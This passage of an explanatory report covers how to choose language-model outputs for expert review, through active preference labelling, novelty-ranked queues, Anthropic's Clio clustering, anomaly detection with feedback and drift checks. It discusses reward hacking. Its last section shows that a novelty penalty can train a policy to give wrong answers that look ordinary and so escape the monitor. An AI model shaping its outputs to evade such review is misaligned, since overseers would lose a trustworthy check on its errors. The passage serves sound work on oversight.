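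The pool contained 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out human preferences equally well. It needed 68 per cent fewer when the researchers tested the same preference models on summaries of news articles. On Reddit posts, the reduction was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Using U alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. Only about 70 per cent of the prompts in its batches were distinct, whereas nearly all of BAL-PM's batches had no repeated prompts.

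The saving may have been unusually large because the pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with an average of between six and seven comparisons each. If the comparisons were evenly spread, 14,000 random labels would cover only about 9,300 of them. A rule against labelling the same prompt twice might achieve part of the saving. The health service's questions seldom repeat exactly, so random selection would waste fewer labels there.

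BAL-PM also measures spread only among prompts, and a varied set of prompts can still come with pairs of responses that differ only in length. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered across the embedding space. Such prompts are another example of harmless novelty, but here they waste training labels.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs by Fisher information, which measures how much a label is expected to narrow down the reward model's weights. For a linear final layer, this is the pair's weighted contribution to the matrix V in the error bound, p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where d is the difference between the embeddings and p is the predicted chance that one response wins. A larger difference adds information, but it often comes with a larger reward gap, which makes the verdict predictable. The most informative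 pairs therefore have a moderate reward gap. With one feature of weight 1, for example, the information is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 for a difference of about 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at 4.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, as uncertainty sampling does. The two approaches are compatible when the embedding has many features. Among pairs with nearly equal rewards, those with very different answers are much more useful to label, because the verdict is unpredictable and d is large. Near-copies of an answer also have nearly equal rewards, but a verdict on them gives the model almost no information.

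Shen and colleagues report that their method outperformed other selection methods across several open models and datasets, and that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that reward models trained on its selected comparisons were significantly stronger than those trained on pairs chosen by fixed rules. This result is encouraging for active selection in general, but it doesn't test coverage, because the paper leaves explicit diversity constraints to future work.

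Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active selection with random selection when training policies of up to seven billion parameters by online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. With the same number of labels, active selection did not meaningfully improve on random selection in how often the trained policy's responses beat the original's. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

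Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge, and the results varied widely between runs. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. Two other models benefited much less.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses are already varied enough for random selection to provide diversity with little computation. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in policy-implied reward. It had no term for spread, so the experiment doesn't test coverage, and they say diversity-based selection still needs testing.

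The 33 per cent saving that Melo and colleagues measured is therefore the most useful figure here for a team considering a spread term. If it carried over to the health service, about 670 chosen pairs would train the reward model as well as 1,000 random ones. At 100 pairs a day, that would save the experts just over three days. To check whether it does carry over, the team could label equal numbers of chosen and random pairs, train a reward model on each set, and compare both models on a separate random sample. Testing them on pairs picked by the selection method would favour the model trained on chosen pairs.

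## Running a review queue on novelty scores

In a daily review queue, software ranks outputs by novelty score and groups the high-scoring ones. Experts read a few from each group, along with a random sample of the lower-scoring outputs. The team then uses the experts' verdicts to adjust the ranking and update the reference set. A mistake at one step can last for weeks, because each day's verdicts affect the next day's ranking.

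Suppose the health service, with its 10,000 answers a day, spends 150 of its 200 readings on novel answers and 50 on random ones.

### Grouping similar answers before review

A measles outbreak might prompt 400 questions in one day on a subject the experts haven't yet reviewed. Even if all the answers are sound, their high novelty scores could crowd other answers out of the review queue. To prevent this, the software can take the 600 highest-scoring answers, divide them into 50 clusters and pick three at random from each. If the measles answers form four clusters, they take up 12 of the 150 places.

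Three readings will usually expose a cluster that is mostly wrong, but they can't clear one. In a large cluster where a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance that m random readings include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Experts who read three answers from a cluster have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error if half the answers are wrong, but only a 14 per cent chance if one in 20 is. Even if 63 per cent of the answers are wrong, all three will be correct one time in 20. Experts should therefore read more of a cluster when they find an error, and they shouldn't approve a whole cluster after three good answers.

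In *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, Das, Islam and colleagues (2019) make the reading list more varied without a separate clustering step. Their detector divides the data into many regions. From the ten highest-scoring items, it picks three whose regions overlap as little as possible. On most of their datasets, the analyst saw a wider range of items this way than by reading the top three, and found as many anomalies.

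### Clustering conversations at Anthropic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations so that staff can look for misuse. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by topic. Software then embeds and clusters the summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts can browse the clusters on a map and colour them by size, growth or safety-classifier scores. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The system recovered the correct broad category for 94 per cent of 19,476 synthetic conversations.

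Staff using Clio, which doesn't rank conversations by novelty, noticed a large cluster in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A score that looked for outliers within the day's traffic would have ranked these conversations low because they resembled one another, as it does repeated errors.

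Staff also used Clio when they expected problems but couldn't predict which ones. They ran it after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Suspicious clusters often led to further runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, account removals.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary runs, it also discards small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example cut-off. Anthropic doesn't apply this cut-off in safety investigations, but a single odd conversation can still go unnoticed in a larger cluster. A novelty score could help because it ranks each conversation separately.

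Neither these case studies nor Metzger's estimates for the Pali translations provide a controlled comparison of a live queue with random review. The case studies describe what staff found, but not how much they would have found by reading the same number of random conversations. Metzger's estimates compare reading by novelty score with random reading, but they use labels collected for a study rather than verdicts from a working queue.

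### Reserving readings for a random sample

A team can make that comparison itself if it reserves part of its review budget for randomly chosen answers. The health service draws its 50 random answers from the 9,850 that the experts won't otherwise read that day. If two of the 50 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4 per cent, or about 394 errors among the 9,850.

One day's estimate is very uncertain, but it becomes more precise as the team pools results from more days. The table assumes that the experts keep finding errors at the same rate and uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion.

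| Days pooled | Random answers read | Wrong | 95 per cent interval for the error rate | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1.1 to 13.5 per cent | 110 to 1,330 |
| 5 | 250 | 10 | 2.2 to 7.2 per cent | 220 to 710 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40 | 3.0 to 5.4 per cent | 290 to 530 |

Suppose the 150 novelty readings find 18 errors a day, a rate of 12 per cent. That is three times the rate for random reading and well above the break-even point. But the queue catches only 18 of roughly 412 errors, or about 4 per cent. Without the random sample, the manager would know about those 18 but couldn't estimate how many others were missed, which here is roughly 394.

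The random sample also reduces the number of errors reviewers find. If they used those 50 readings on outputs chosen by novelty score, and the error rate stayed at 12 per cent, they would find six errors instead of two, or about four more a day. The service could reduce the random share once it has a good estimate, then raise it again whenever the model changes.

Reading outputs at random is a poor way to find rare errors. If a particular dangerous mistake occurs once a day, a random sample of 1,000 outputs over 20 days has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Choosing outputs by novelty score may work much better if the mistake looks unusual.

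Experts shouldn't know whether the software picked an answer at random or for its novelty score. If they expect the random ones to be sound, they may read them less carefully and miss errors, which would make the novelty queue look better than it is.

Anthropic used a random sample of conversations to check its safety classifiers. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and staff compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two correlated at 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so this check could not reveal problems that both the model and the classifiers missed.

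### Learning from verdicts

If experts have marked 20 medical answers in verse as harmless, the software should stop putting verse at the top of the queue. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for this. An analyst labels the highest-ranked item as a real anomaly or as harmless, and the software reweights the detector before choosing the next item.

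The detector averages many simple scores, each based on a different random combination of the data's coordinates. After each verdict, the software looks for weights for this average that put the confirmed anomalies in the top 3 per cent of averaged scores and the harmless items below that. It also keeps the weights close to their starting values, so that a few verdicts don't overturn a detector that already works reasonably well.

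Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to an isolation forest. This detector builds many decision trees, typically 100, and each tree splits the data at random until every item is alone. Unusual items tend to be alone after a few splits, so items with short paths through the trees get high scores.

*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) simplified the update. Every branch of every tree starts with a weight of 1, and an item's score is minus the total weight of the branches it passes through. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, a harmless verdict adds 1 to the weight of each of those branches, and a harmful verdict subtracts 1, though no weight can fall below zero.

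Suppose there is only one tree. Answer A is a poem and passes through three branches. Answer B is another poem and passes through four branches, two of which it shares with A. Answer C is a table of doses and passes through five branches, none of which it shares with A. The experts read A first because it has the highest score.

| Answer | Score before the verdict | If A is harmless | If A is harmful |
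|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | Already read | Already read |
| B | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −5 |

B was next in the queue. If A is harmless, each of the two branches that B shares with it now lowers B's score by 2, so B falls behind C. If A is harmful, those branches don't lower its score, and B's lead over C grows.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the update on activity logs from three computers that a security team had attacked as an exercise. The detector ranked processes, files and network connections, and a simulated analyst gave the correct verdict on each. The table shows the average number of reviews needed to reach the first malicious item.

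| Computer | Malicious items | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 of 137,000 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 51 of 372,000 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 51 of 78,000 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

These savings are large, but the analyst never reached many of the malicious items, because they behaved much like ordinary ones. Feedback doesn't solve the problem of errors that resemble ordinary outputs.

Gains on other data varied. In the 2017 study, the isolation forest sometimes found twice as many anomalies with feedback as without it. The largest gain in the 2019 study was 250 per cent, on data about thyroid disease. In Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, feedback made the results slightly worse on one group of benchmarks.

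These four studies used tables of measurements and computer logs, with simulated analysts who knew the right answers. None tested language-model outputs. The 2019 paper suggests the method could work on text if a neural network first turned it into embeddings, but does not test this.

Astronomers use active anomaly discovery with real experts. *SNAD* (2026) describes a project that searches for unusual objects in the sky and has published a software library that includes the method. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes a version that changes its weights only when an expert rejects a candidate. Siddiqui and colleagues found that learning only from verdicts that an item was harmless was generally better than using no feedback, but sometimes much worse than learning from both kinds of verdict.

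Marking an output as harmless can also push a real error down the review list. In the 2019 study, one type of anomaly in a dataset on yeast proteins was partly mixed in with ordinary items. Feedback helped find the first few, which were close together, but the ranking without feedback later found more. Das and colleagues explain that marking an ordinary item as harmless lowered the rank of any anomaly near it. The health service would have the same problem if experts approved a correct answer about a rare drug and the software then lowered the rank of an answer giving a tenfold overdose of that drug.

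Harmful verdicts can cause the opposite problem by filling the queue with copies of an error the experts already know about. Once the experts have confirmed a pattern, the team should search for all its copies separately and remove them from the novelty queue, so that the experts can read something new.

### Updating the reference set

If the team stores each verdict with its answer, the software can measure the distance to the nearest sound answer separately from the distance to the nearest wrong one. A new answer then needn't count as familiar just because it resembles a reviewed error.

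| Distance to nearest sound answer | Distance to nearest wrong answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | Leave it to the random sample |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | Treat it as a likely copy of a known error |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | Put it in the novelty queue |
| 0.06 | 0.07 | Have an expert read it |

In the last case, a sound answer and a wrong one have almost the same embedding, so distance doesn't show which one the new answer matches. If this happens often on one subject, the team should switch to an encoder that separates the two, or check that subject some other way.

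Only answers that someone has read should enter the reference set as sound. Suppose the team reads three answers from a cluster of 100 about measles, finds them sound, and adds all 100 to the set. If ten of the 97 unread answers are wrong, later answers that repeat those errors will be close to an approved answer, and the novelty queue will skip them.

A verdict can also go out of date, so the team should record when an expert gave it and which medical guideline they used. When the guideline changes, the team can find the affected answers and have someone recheck them. The team should keep the wrong answers even after developers fix the model, because a later version may repeat the mistake.

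### Drift as the policy changes

When developers retrain the policy, its outputs can change in style, subject and error rate at once. The reference set is then outdated, so conformal thresholds give too many false alarms. The team also shouldn't pool random samples from before and after the change. If the error rate rises from 4 to 8 per cent halfway through the sampling period, the pooled estimate will be about 6 per cent, which is wrong for both versions.

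The 2019 study includes a test for this kind of change. For each tree in an isolation forest, the software records what share of the data ends up at each endpoint. When new data arrive, it compares the new shares with the old ones. A tree counts as changed if the difference is larger than one would expect between two random halves of the old data. If at least ten of 100 trees have changed, the software replaces the changed trees with ones built from the new data.

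Replacing a tree also discards what the detector learned from verdicts about its branches, so a team that replaces trees too quickly loses useful feedback. If it replaces them too slowly, the ranking reflects problems the model no longer has. On a dataset about forest cover, the test helped the analyst find 80 per cent of the anomalies, compared with 63 to 78 per cent when the software replaced a fixed share of trees each time. On two other datasets, the best fixed share did slightly better, but a team wouldn't know in advance which share to choose.

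A reference set that is continually updated with the model's recent answers can hide slow drift. If the average answer moves 0.02 units a day in the same direction, it will be 0.6 units from a fixed first-day set after a month, but only 0.02 units from the previous day's answers. The health service should therefore keep one fixed reference set to track how far the model's answers have moved, and a second, updated one to choose which answers people read each day.

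Neither distance shows whether the model has become better or worse. After each large change, experts need to read a new random sample, measure the error rates again and check that novel answers are still wrong more often than familiar ones.

### When novelty becomes a training penalty

Developers can train the policy to avoid novel answers, as Miao and colleagues did with InfoRM's distance penalty. This can reduce reward hacking, but it also trains the policy to produce answers that get low novelty scores, including wrong ones.

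Suppose the policy can give one of three answers to a question, and developers subtract the novelty score from the reward-model score.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Novelty score | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and bizarre | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong but ordinary-looking | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The penalty shifts training from favouring the bizarre answer, which a novelty queue would probably catch, to favouring the ordinary-looking wrong answer, which has the same novelty score as the sound one. If the reward model had given that wrong answer 3 points instead of 5, training with the penalty would have favoured the sound answer. Whether the penalty improves the answers therefore depends on the reward model's errors on familiar-looking text, where the novelty score doesn't help.

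After this kind of training, a fall in novelty scores is weak evidence of improvement, because the policy was trained to lower them. The team can keep a second detector that uses a different encoder and is never used in training. But the two encoders may represent text in similar ways, so training against one detector can also lower the other's scores.

Random review doesn't depend on any encoder. If novelty scores fall during training while the error rate in random samples stays at 4 per cent, the policy has learned to produce outputs that score as more familiar but are no more accurate. The team should then move reviews from the novelty queue to random samples, or to outputs chosen by a signal that still helps reviewers find errors.
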